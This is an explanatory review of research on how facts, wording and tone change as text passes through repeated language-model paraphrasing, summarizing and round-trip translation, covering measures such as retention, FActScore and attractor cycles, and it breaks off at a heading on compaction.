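# What survives when text passes through chains of language model paraphrases

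## How a rewriting chain works and how survival is measured

A rewriting chain is a sequence of calls to language models (programs that generate text) in which each call receives only the previous call's output and a fixed instruction. Such chains arise wherever software passes text from one model to the next. For example, one model may condense a news report, another rewrite the result, and a third reformat it for a different audience. An AI agent (a model that works through a task over many calls) may send its findings to a second agent. When an agent's context window (the amount of text it can read at once) fills up, the software may replace its earlier history with a summary. The final reader seldom sees the original text. Researchers track what remains of the original after a given number of rewrites and try to explain why some kinds of content last and others do not.

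In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to translate an English news sentence into Thai and back a hundred times. The original sentence reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000.

| Round trips | Main party | Object | The sum of money | Outcome |
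|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a lorry driver, who gets a fine | a load of slabs | £50,000, the car's value | a passing car is a write-off |
| 2 | a lorry driver, who gets a fine | one stone slab | up to £50,000, the car's value | damage to a passing car |
| 10 | a bus, which gets a fine | a large rock | $50,000, the fine | passing cars swerve off the road |
| 50 | a bus, which gets compensation | a large rock | $50,000, the compensation | damage and an explosion |
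| 100 | a small car, which gets compensation | a large rock | $50,000, the compensation | an accident and an explosion |

Every version is a fluent sentence about an incident on a road. The digits 50,000 survive all the way, but the currency changes, and the amount becomes a fine and then a payment. The rewrites also add an explosion that was not in the original. This is a bad case, since the model is small and Thai caused the fastest loss of the six languages the researchers tried. But it shows that whether a number survived can depend on whether we check only the digits or also what they measure.

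### The chain and its five tasks

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write one step of a chain as

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t \mid C)$$

Here $s_0$ is the original text, $s_t$ is the text after $t$ steps, $C$ is the instruction and $T$ is the model. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the next text at random from its possible outputs. The same original can therefore produce a different chain each time, so a careful experiment runs many chains from one starting text. The model has no memory of earlier calls, so only the text carries information from one step to the next.

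Papers differ in what they count as one iteration. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's work, an iteration is one model call. In the lorry example, it is a round trip of two calls, each with a different instruction, so the last row of the table comes after 200 calls. In Mohamed and colleagues' chains, an iteration with four intermediate languages takes five calls.

The evidence on chains also mixes five tasks. A paraphrase should change the wording and keep all the meaning. A summary has to be shorter than its source, so it must omit something. Translation replaces nearly every word and should keep the meaning; experiments usually translate the text back into its original language so that researchers can compare versions. A relay passes on a message in full, as when one agent hands another a job with its names, deadlines and prohibitions. Compaction replaces an agent's working history with a summary.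 As the agent keeps working, the next compaction summarizes that summary along with new material, so only the older material has been rewritten more than once.

What counts as a failure depends on the task. Leaving out a vote count may be good editing in a summary, but it is an error when the task is to relay the whole message. A paper's name for its task does not always match its instructions. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe their chains as transmission, but they ask each model to share "the important parts" of the text, which invites it to leave out the rest. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, told every model to reissue the complete message, and argues that the steep losses in other experiments come from tasks that transform content or from weak models.

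### Why a later text cannot know more than an earlier one

Information theory sets a limit on all such chains. It uses a quantity called mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$. If $X$ influences $Z$ only by way of $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$. This is the data processing inequality. For a rewriting chain it becomes

$$I(s_0; s_{t+1}) \leq I(s_0; s_t)$$

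A later text in the chain cannot carry more information about the original than an earlier one did. Rewriting can lose information by turning different texts into the same one. For example, one article may give a budget of $4.7 million and another $4.6 million, and a step may turn both into "nearly $5 million". After that, neither a reader nor a more capable model later in the chain can tell from the text which article it came from.

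A step can still add new information to the text. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) distinguishes losing information, which happens when different messages converge on one, from gaining it, which happens when one message can turn into several. The explosion in the lorry story is new information of this kind. It makes the text more detailed but adds no information about the original.

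The data-processing inequality rules out any gain in information along a chain, but it doesn't give a rate of loss. A chain of perfect copies satisfies it and loses nothing. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys stronger versions that give a rate. For many noisy channels, each pass keeps at most a share $\eta$ of the information, where $\eta$ is below 1. The paper's simplest example is a channel that flips each binary digit with probability $\delta$, for which $\eta = (1-2\delta)^2$. If one digit in twenty flips, $\eta$ is 0.81, and at most about 12% of the information is left after ten passes. Language models are far more complicated than this channel, but for them too, steady decay of this kind holds only if any two inputs can produce the same output. If two inputs never produce the same output, the distinction between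 them can survive any number of passes.

A fact that has dropped out of a chain may return. Suppose an article mentions that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one step deletes the year, and a later model restores it from what it learned in training. If the article had misprinted the year as 1988, the later model would probably still have written 1989, so the restored date is evidence about the model, not the article. Training gives the fact a second route into the later text, so the inequality holds only when conditioned on what the model had already learned, $W$: $I(X;Z \mid W) \leq I(X;Y \mid W)$. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this conditional form to bound how much private data a chain of agents can leak.

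Guessing can also restore a fact. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) considers a planner whose incoming reports leave $h$ equally likely candidates for the right answer. If the planner can check $q$ of them against the source records, its chance of success is at most $(q+1)/h$. With ten candidates, the limit is 10% without checks, however long the planner reasons, and 50% with four checks.

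The same logic applies to agents that work from one another's summaries. Tran and Kiela (2026) point out in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that, for an ideal reader, a message computed from a context cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the full context. Real models are not ideal readers. One may well do better with a good short summary than with a long, cluttered history, and the theorem does not rule this out.

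*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) extends the argument to copies of a model that debate one another. In this setting, the inequality holds on average as long as the debaters see only each other's outputs, and recovery requires reintroducing the source evidence. In one test, debate preserved 88% of the baseline accuracy, while a score for how well the evidence supported each answer's claims fell by 43%. A true-or-false verdict contains very little information, so it can remain after most of the reasons for it are lost.

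### Retention and half-life

Retention is the share of tracked items from the original that are still present after a number of steps. The simplest model gives every item the same probability $p$ of surviving each step. Retention after $t$ steps is then $p^t$, and the half-life, the number of steps after which half the items are gone, is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$. With $p = 0.95$, 36% of items remain after 20 steps and the half-life is 13.5 steps. Small changes in $p$ have a large effect over a long chain. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases the half-life to 69 steps.

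In a different model, the items fall into two groups. If a third of them never disappear and the rest halve in number at each step, retention after $t$ steps is $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^t$.

| Steps | Every item survives each step with probability 0.95 | A third never lost, the rest halve each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 67% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 35% |
| 10 | 60% | 33% |
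| 20 | 36% | 33% |
| 50 | 8% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 33% |

At 20 steps the two columns are nearly equal, so measurements taken only at that point would not distinguish the two texts. By 100 steps one text has lost almost all its original facts while the other has lost no more than it had at step 20, so the shape of the curve matters more than any single point on it.

A curve that drops and then levels off cannot come from a constant risk shared by all items, because the same fraction would then survive each step. In the second column, that fraction instead rises from 67% at the first step to 75% at the second and 83% at the third. It rises because the fragile items are lost early and the later averages describe the durable ones, not because the model paraphrases more accurately. In terms of Polyanskiy and Wu's result, some distinctions pass through each step with almost no confusion.

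Survival may also level off because the text gets shorter, leaving the model less to cut. Which items survive might then depend on chance in the first few steps, with little lost afterwards. Repeated runs from the same original can distinguish this from selection by kind of content. If survival depended on chance, each run would end with a different set of items, and every item would survive in roughly the same share of runs. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains levelled off at 34% of items, but the place name survived in every run, and the half-life was one step for hedges and more than a hundred for sums of money. Shortening may also contribute, but this pattern requires such selection. It also makes an overall half-life a poor summary. The overall half-life in the second column above is two steps, which describes neither group of items.

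### What each measure can miss

Computing retention requires deciding whether each item is still in the text. The simplest test is an exact string match, which searches the new text for the item's original wording. It requires no judgment by a model and suits codes, names and quantities that must stay identical. However, it counts a harmless rewording as a loss, and it can count a fact as retained when it has become wrong. For example, a search for "50,000" would find the number in every version of the lorry story, even if the fact it belonged to had changed.

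Question-answering recall tests the relation as well as the string. In Zeng's version, a second model (the grader) reads only the rewritten message and answers twelve fixed questions, and a program compares its answers with the true ones. A grader that reads only the tenth version of the lorry story should find no answer when asked what the car was worth. Zeng found that the two measures could disagree in either direction, because string match was too strict on reworded facts and too lenient on garbled ones. Question-answering recall also misses whatever the questions leave out, and a grader may misread the message or fill a gap from general knowledge. Zeng guarded against gap-filling by inventing all the facts and telling the grader to reply "unknown" when the message lacked the answer.

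Mohamed and colleagues relied on FActScore, a measure from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the fraction that a reference source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{supported atomic facts in } y}{\text{all atomic facts in } y}$$

In a chain, the reference source is the original text. FActScore measures precision, the share of claims in the rewrite that the original supports. It does not measure recall, the share of facts in the original that the rewrite still states. If an original has 26 facts and a rewrite states nine of them correctly and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 35%. A falling FActScore therefore indicates altered or invented claims, and a chain that only deletes can keep a perfect score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) computes both precision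 and recall and combines them in their harmonic mean, which would be 51% for this rewrite.

FActScore also gives every fact the same weight, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists as one of the method's three assumptions. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this equal weighting on model answers to 6,733 queries. They made two altered copies of each answer, one without its most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. FActScore was about the same for the intact answers and those missing the key fact, and it fell by only 5 to 7% when the key fact was wrong. Ordinary recall has a similar problem. For open-ended questions, the reference lists held about 24 items on average, so omitting one lowers recall by about four points, whether it is the answer itself or a passing detail.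 A long handoff could likewise omit an agent's only prohibition with just as small a drop in recall.

Other measures compare whole texts. BLEU, an older score from machine translation, counts shared sequences of words, so it drops when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Embedding similarity compares lists of numbers, called embeddings, that a model produces from each text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Changing one figure or deleting a caveat hardly alters the subject, so a high score shows that a text has kept its topic but not that it has kept its facts. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, similarity to the original was still about 0.78 after two-thirds of the tracked items had gone.

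Tone, confidence and balance can't be counted the way names and numbers can, so researchers often ask a model to rate them on a scale. They usually validate the model by comparing its ratings with those of people, but Shin's results suggest that human ratings may be an unreliable standard. Ten people rated the faithfulness of 30 items in Korean, and three rated 200 items in English. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was no higher than 0.018. Two people who did both exercises shifted their ratings by 0.8 to 1.4 points between the two. The panels were small, and Shin limits the conclusion to rating practices now common in the field, so clearer instructions might produce better agreement. For now, measurements of whether a name or number survived are more reliable than measurements of how confident or balanced a text sounds.

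## Where repeated rewriting settles

Many chains change a text a lot in the first few steps and very little after that. A fixed point is a text that the next step returns unchanged. A cycle is a set of texts that a chain visits repeatedly in the same order, and its period is the number of texts in the set. Either can be an attractor, which is a text, a small set of texts or a level of some property, such as length, that chains move towards from many starting points.

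In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the sentence "We begin with a prologue" and had it repeatedly rephrase its own output. It replaced "begin" with "start", then "start" with "begin", and kept alternating. Llama-3.1-8B also ended up alternating between two sentences, "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", but neither was the original. The word "we" disappeared at the first step and never came back.

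If a model always gives the same output for the same input, and the length of its texts is limited, each of its chains must end in a fixed point or a cycle. There are only finitely many possible texts, so the chain must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat what followed. This could take a very long time. If a sentence had a million possible paraphrases and the model moved between them by an arbitrary fixed rule, the first repeat would typically come after about a thousand steps. The two prologue chains repeated themselves at steps 2 and 3, so the rule these models follow is far from arbitrary.

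### Why a paraphrase resembles the text two steps earlier

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 15 paraphrases on 1,000 English sentences, with eight models from Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. They used 300 English paragraphs for further tests. At each step the model produced ten candidate paraphrases, and the one it assigned the highest probability became the input for the next step.

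To compare two texts, the researchers used a normalized edit distance $d$. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and scales the count so that 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different. Their measure of cycling, the 2-periodicity degree, is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d(T_3, T_1) + d(T_4, T_2) + \dots + d(T_M, T_{M-2})}{M-2}$$

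where $T_i$ is the text after $i$ steps and $M$ is the number of steps. If every text from the third onwards is identical to the one two steps before it, $\tau$ is 1. In English, $\tau$ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers single out a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, for its particularly strong cycles.

Showing that a chain is cycling requires both a high $\tau$ and a difference between neighbouring texts, because a text that never changes also scores 1. Wang and colleagues compared every pair of steps and found that texts from even steps resembled each other, as did texts from odd steps. In one test with a more elaborate prompt, texts two steps apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68.

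The cycles are usually inexact. In one chain about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini called it a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority" at step 7, a "protection" against "overpowering the minority" at step 8, and a "safeguard" against "dominating" again at step 9. The sentence still differed from step 7, because "a majority of 51 senators" had become "a simple majority of 51 senators."

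Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by the fact that paraphrasing is invertible, meaning that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. A model also assigns some wordings of the same content much higher probability than others. Suppose A is the most probable wording and B the second most probable. When the model receives A, the instruction to reword rules out A, so it writes B. When it receives B, it writes A again, because it has no memory of earlier steps. When a human author's wording is not among the most probable, as is often the case, the chain leaves it at the first step and does not return.

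The models' probabilities fit this account. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, with 1 for a text the model was certain to produce. Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of each paraphrase given the text before it, and the reverse perplexity of each text given the paraphrase after it. The reverse perplexity started high, so a model would rarely have produced the human sentence from its own paraphrase. It then fell quickly until the two figures were about equal, meaning a model was about as likely to produce a text from its paraphrase as the paraphrase from the text. Over the same steps, the ten candidates grew more alike.

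To test the explanation more directly, the researchers showed the model the previous text as well as the current one and asked for wording that differed from both. The chains then cycled with period three, as the explanation predicts. A model that has to avoid both A and B must produce a third wording, C, before it can return to A. Still, the researchers write that the reasons for the fall in reverse perplexity need more study.

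Other invertible tasks gave similar scores on paragraphs: 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.86 for polishing, 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese, and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style. The last two tasks alternate between two instructions, so a period of two is built in. Their scores indicate how little the text changed between successive versions in the same language or style.

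A task that lets the model leave a text unchanged should produce fixed points instead of cycles. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, a much newer model from OpenAI, revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. The prompt asked for clearer writing and told the model to preserve every claim and number. They compared two settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable word, every abstract reached a fixed point, after 2.6 steps on average. The first revision changed about 6% of the text, and the tenth 0.03%.

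At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came through at least one step unchanged, but only 56% came through the last step unchanged. So with sampling, a text that stays the same at one step can still change at the next. Even at temperature 0, 8% of the abstracts changed at the last step, although all of them had come through some earlier step unchanged. The model therefore did not always give the same output for the same input, so the argument that chains must end in exact repetition applies only approximately to real systems.

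### What randomness and mixed models change

Wang and colleagues tried to break the cycles in three ways. They raised GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, chose one of four prompts at random at each step, and alternated between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Higher temperatures made the texts differ more, but the period-two pattern persisted in all three tests, and temperatures above 1.5 produced nonsense. In the chains with several models, Llama-3-8B assigned higher and higher probability to successive paraphrases, even when other models had written them. All these models therefore favour some of the same wordings, perhaps because they were trained on similar text.

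Larger disruptions had more effect. A prompt that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered $\tau$ from 0.80 to 0.67. In another test, the researchers altered 5% of the text after every step. Replacing words with synonyms lowered $\tau$ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. After the first paraphrase, the models themselves mostly replaced words with synonyms, so the next step could easily handle one more such replacement.

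Geng and colleagues took 150 opening sentences each from film scripts, book summaries and BBC news, and rephrased them 50 times with four models. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, the chains typically reached a fixed point or short cycle after a few steps. They produced many more distinct sentences under sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probability. The researchers extended GPT-4o-mini's sampled chains to 500 steps, at a temperature of 0.7.

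| GPT-4o-mini with sampling | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sentences in the first 50 steps (mean) | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Distinct sentences in all 500 steps (mean) | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with at most 3 distinct sentences in the last 50 steps | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Chains that still produced a new sentence in the last 50 steps | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

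New sentences kept appearing, but less often over time. For film scripts and book summaries, one appeared about every second step at first and about every fifth or sixth step after step 50. The chains also kept returning to earlier sentences. Geng and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the sentences that each chain visited at least five times, about ten per chain. The model predicted that a chain would spend 62 to 74% of its time on these sentences in the long run. It predicted the later part of the chains no better than a simple count of the earlier visits did, so the chains had not reached a steady state even after 500 steps.

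These results conflict less with the attractor cycles than they seem to. Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if a single character differed, whereas $\tau$ takes partial resemblance into account, so a chain can keep producing new strings that are close to old ones. How each step's output is chosen also matters. Wang and colleagues' program always passed on the most probable of ten candidates, which removes much of the randomness. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the cycles weakened and little meaning was lost. Picking the least probable candidate weakened the cycles further but preserved the meaning less well.

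With sampling, mixing prompts or models increased variety but did not end the repetition. When Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash, some sentences still recurred word for word. Longer texts have more room to vary. In 50-step chains of paragraph rewrites, whole paragraphs seldom recurred, but single sentences often did. One of them, "Sue now has two children and is expecting a third", appeared 46 times.

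Claims about attractors are less reliable for sampled chains than for greedy ones. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) makes the general point that sampling makes it harder to say which starting texts lead to which attractor, because the same text can develop differently on different runs.

### Why looser tasks pull harder

Repeated rewriting can also change a text's character, such as how rude or how cheerful it is. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) took 20 texts from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments and passed each through chains of 50 steps. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times. They used a classifier to estimate toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language,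 and a word list to score positivity. They calculated difficulty from sentence length and the share of long words, and measured length in characters.

For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps, $x_{50}$, from the value in the original text, $x_0$:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, applying this rule repeatedly brings every text to the same level, $I/(1-s)$. Perez and colleagues call this level the attractor's position and define its strength as $1-|s|$. For example, with $s = 0.2$ and $I = 0.4$, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. On the positivity scale, which runs from −1 to 1, a gloomy text at −0.5 would end at 0.3 and a cheerful one at 0.9 would end at 0.58, shrinking the gap between them from 1.4 to 0.28. A pull this strong over 50 steps can be nearly invisible at any single step, because each step needs to close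 only about 3% of the distance to the attractor.

All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. This is a weak finding, since any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies. Strength measures how little the starting value matters, which is different from how closely the final texts agree. For instance, the positivity scores of the two Llama models fell into two separate groups, and no single position describes both groups.

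Of the three tasks, continuation had the strongest attractors, followed by inspiration and then rephrasing. On a scale from 0 to 1, attractors were 0.22 to 0.42 stronger for continuation than for rephrasing (95% credible interval). Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Inspiration and continuation made texts more positive than rephrasing did. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. The certainty a text expresses can also converge.

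One of the original texts was an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had mocked his service. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the writer still ended the friendship and mentioned Vietnam, but the insults had turned into a complaint about a "lack of empathy". After 50 rounds of inspiration, the text was general advice about forming authentic connections, and after 50 continuations it was a tribute to a dead friend.

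An instruction to preserve the meaning keeps each output close to its input. A looser instruction leaves more choices to the model, which makes them according to the same habits at every step. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a related mathematical result from Griffiths and Kalish (2007). They considered a chain of learners in which each learns from the previous learner's examples and produces examples for the next. If the learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the chain converges to what they believed before seeing any examples. Language models may not meet the proof's assumptions, and Perez and colleagues avoided assuming that models hold such prior beliefs.

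A separate experiment tested the role of constraint, since continuing a text differs from rephrasing it in other ways too. Llama-3-8B was told to write a new text based on the one it received, with changes at one of five levels from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors grew stronger as the permitted changes grew, except for length, which an instruction about the size of changes does little to constrain. Raising the temperature also strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and inspiration, but not for continuation, which was already loosely constrained.

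When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in a chain, the attractor often, but not always, lay between the attractors of chains that used only one of the two models.

A short instruction to be accurate can keep messages closer to the original. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, includes a replication of a different telephone game, by Liu and colleagues (2025). In that game, 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The replication used GPT-3.5 and ran 100 chains with this instruction, 100 without it, and 100 with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the accuracy instruction, the messages' embedding similarity to the original fell by about 0.011 more per step than with it, or about 0.16 more over the whole chain.

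The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the chains without an instruction and those told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079), but a p-value this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 doesn't show that the two behave alike. The audit also criticizes Perez and colleagues, among others, for using agents without memory. That is a fair objection to using such chains to model human gossip, but software that passes text from one model call to the next often has no memory either.

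### Stable wording and preserved meaning

A chain's wording can converge while its meaning stays mostly the same. In Wang and colleagues' chains, embedding similarity to the original fell at the first paraphrase and then stayed nearly level for most models. The models with the strongest cycles also kept the highest similarity. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, tracked repeated paraphrasing using only embeddings and found that chains settled in a single region without alternating. This is probably because two wordings of the same content have nearly the same embedding, so a cycle of two texts looks like one point. When Tacheny instead told the model to negate the text at each step, the chain did not settle.

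If several wordings of a message end in the same cycle, the later texts no longer contain information about which one the chain started from. Paraphrasing can therefore erase whatever depended on the exact wording, even if every fact survives.

A chain can also settle after a mistake. One of Wang and colleagues' sample paragraphs praises Australia and says that goods from all over the world "are made right here on our shores". The first paraphrase says that they "are available right here in Australia", and the following versions vary the phrasing but never mention local manufacture. In Wu and colleagues' study, a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first and last versions of ten abstracts and gave all of them full marks for technical fidelity, but the prompt in that study required fidelity.

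One of Geng and colleagues' translation chains began with a present-tense sentence about Elizabeth reading Darcy's letter. The first round trip through French put it in the past tense, and the English then stayed the same for many rounds, except that it occasionally switched between "mix" and "mixture" of emotions. Likewise, Mohamed and colleagues' lorry story had the same wrong object and the same wrong use of the money at round 100 as at round 50. Once a chain repeats exactly, further steps lose nothing more but cannot restore what earlier steps lost.

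Program code makes the difference easy to check, because a test can show whether a program works. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) studies what happens when a model repeatedly looks for bugs in its own corrected code. Some chains reached a fixed point because the model reported no more bugs, and others because the software could not find the passage the model tried to replace. Some cycles of period two alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final code worked depended on whether the chain stopped after an odd or an even number of steps.

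## Which facts last through repeated summarizing and translation

To find out which kinds of facts remain once a chain settles, Ghafouri and Ferrara used an invented 195-word news article about a city called Riverside, which plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three public libraries. The article gives the city council's 6–3 vote, a completion date, the floor space and jobs the project should add, and a poll of residents. It quotes the library director, who welcomes the plan, and a councilman who voted against it because he expects cost overruns.

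The researchers marked 26 items in the article and ran 100 chains of 100 steps. Each step prompted Gemini 3.0 Flash, a fast model from Google, to share "the important parts" of what it had received. On average, 8.8 of the 26 items (34%) remained at the end. Almost all the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words, although the prompt set no length limit.

| Kind of item | Number tracked | Examples | Present after 100 steps | Half-life in steps |
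|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | Riverside | 100% | over 100 |
| Organization | 1 | City Council | 50% | over 100 |
| Money | 1 | $4.7 million | over 50% | over 100 |
| Quantities | 3 | 12,000 square feet, 35 jobs | over 50% | over 100 |
| Dates | 4 | September 2026, Tuesday | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 1 | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People's names | 3 | Susan Park | 25 to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages | 4 | 62% in favour | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
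| Claims | 3 | the timeline is unrealistic | under 25% | 1 |
| Quotes | 2 | "cost overruns" | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Hedges | 2 | "likely to increase" | under 25% | 1 |
| Duration | 1 | two years | under 25% | 1 to 3 |

A text late in the chain might still report that Riverside will spend $4.7 million on three libraries and create 35 jobs, but omit that a third of the council voted against the plan, and why.

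Most of this loss comes from the shortening. Fifty words is about a quarter of the article's length, so deleting words at random would have left about a quarter of the items. The chains kept a third, so the model kept the tracked items only slightly more often than other words. However, it kept some items much more often than others.

At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to share the text with a human reader, to see whether any lost facts would come back. The average rose from 8.7 items to 8.8. The prompt did not ask the model to restore anything, but one that did could not have recovered many more facts, because the article was invented and the model could not have learned its details in training.

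Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments give little support to their suggestion that such a short text might at least warn readers that something is missing. People who read texts from the ends of chains remembered fewer facts than people who read the originals, but found the texts more credible and polished.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

The 100 chains measure quite precisely how often the 6–3 vote survives in this article. They don't show how vote counts fare in general, because this is the only vote count tested. Five of the twelve kinds of fact had only one item each. Fixing this would require more articles rather than more chains from the same article.

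With one article, we also can't tell whether an item lasted because of its type or because of its role in the story. Riverside is in the first sentence and is the city that spends the money, and $4.7 million is the sum the story is about. Three of the four percentages come from a poll near the end, and the fourth describes a parks project from 2019. Percentages would probably last much longer in an article about an election poll. Position alone does not explain the ranking, since the phrase "over the next two years" is also in the first sentence but disappeared within a few steps, perhaps because the completion date made it redundant.

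Facts of the same kind may also differ in how often they survive, which an average doesn't show. If four dates have an average survival rate of 35%, each could have survived in about a third of the chains, or the completion date could have survived in nearly all of them and the other three only rarely.

The overall 34% figure depends on what the researchers chose to track. Twelve of the 26 items belong to the five kinds that mostly vanished. An article of the same length with more quantities and fewer quotes would have scored higher under the same treatment.

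Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the surviving items as anchors that tell readers who the story is about and where it takes place, but this description fits the place better than the people. The names of the three people survived less often than the floor space and the number of jobs, so texts late in the chain were more likely to include how many jobs the project would create than who supported it.

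The prompt has the largest effect on which facts last. The Riverside prompt was to keep the important parts at every step, so the model repeatedly selected from what it had already selected. When Zeng told strong models to pass on the whole message, they lost almost nothing. The Riverside ranking is therefore evidence of which facts one model selects as important in one story, and it does not show that a model is unable to preserve a percentage or a quotation through a hundred steps.

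### Translation replaces facts

Translation doesn't call for leaving anything out, so translation chains fail differently from summary chains. Mohamed and colleagues, who ran the lorry chain, took 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three sources (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). They translated each document from English into another language and back 100 times, using Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. At each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged what share of the text's claims the original supported.

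They summarized the rate of loss as an average gradient, where a larger number means faster loss. The results for the news articles are below.

| Intermediate language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These numbers are useful for ranking the chains but can't be read as a loss per round. The score ranges from 0 to 1, so a loss of 0.038 in each of 100 rounds would take it far below zero.

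Both models did worst with Thai and best with French, German and Dutch in all three collections. Mohamed and colleagues had expected languages that resemble English to do better, and they point out that the three best languages use the Latin alphabet. Vietnamese uses it too, but Mistral did worse with Vietnamese than with Chinese in every collection, while Llama did better with Vietnamese. Mohamed and colleagues also suggest that a model distorts text more when it translates through a language that was rare in its training data. This fits the results more closely, because the order of the languages would then depend on the model as well as the language.

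Adding French to a Thai chain made little difference. In one test, each round went through both languages in random order, and the program picked Llama or Mistral at random for each call. The average gradient was 0.036, compared with 0.035 for Thai alone with the same random choice of models. The original supported only 6.3% of the claims in the text after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred. With Chinese and German added, the ten-round figure was 5.4%, but each round then took five calls instead of three, which could explain the small drop as well as the extra languages could. Adding a third model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, to the French and Thai chains raised the figure to 7.5%.

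These chains produce texts that are almost entirely about things the original did not say, unlike the late versions of the Riverside article, which are short and accurate. A translator that doesn't recognize a word, or has no exact equivalent for it, still has to write something, and the next call translates that substitute as faithfully as it would have translated the original word. In the lorry story, nothing in the later texts indicated that the large rock was wrong.

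The researchers also tested how much the settings matter, using Llama and 30 of the news articles. With French as the intermediate language and the temperature close to zero, the score fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and was still falling at the end. Low temperature probably helps because the chain soon reaches a text that further rounds barely change.

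A second test compared three prompts. The shortest contained only an instruction to translate. The standard one also included an instruction to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest also prohibited adding, omitting or modifying any detail. The stricter the prompt, the more the chain preserved.

Mohamed and colleagues had the same small models rephrase 30 news articles in English 100 times in a row, with an instruction to keep the full meaning. The share of supported claims still fell steadily and had not levelled off by the end, unlike the number of items in the Riverside chains. One likely reason is that a model can keep swapping words indefinitely, whereas shortening a text soon leaves little to cut.

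All these models date from 2023 and 2024 and have between seven and nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers tested no larger models, and much stronger ones are now in use. The ranking of languages, temperatures and prompts by how much information is lost may well hold for these stronger models, but the speed of the loss probably does not.

### What repeated compaction keeps

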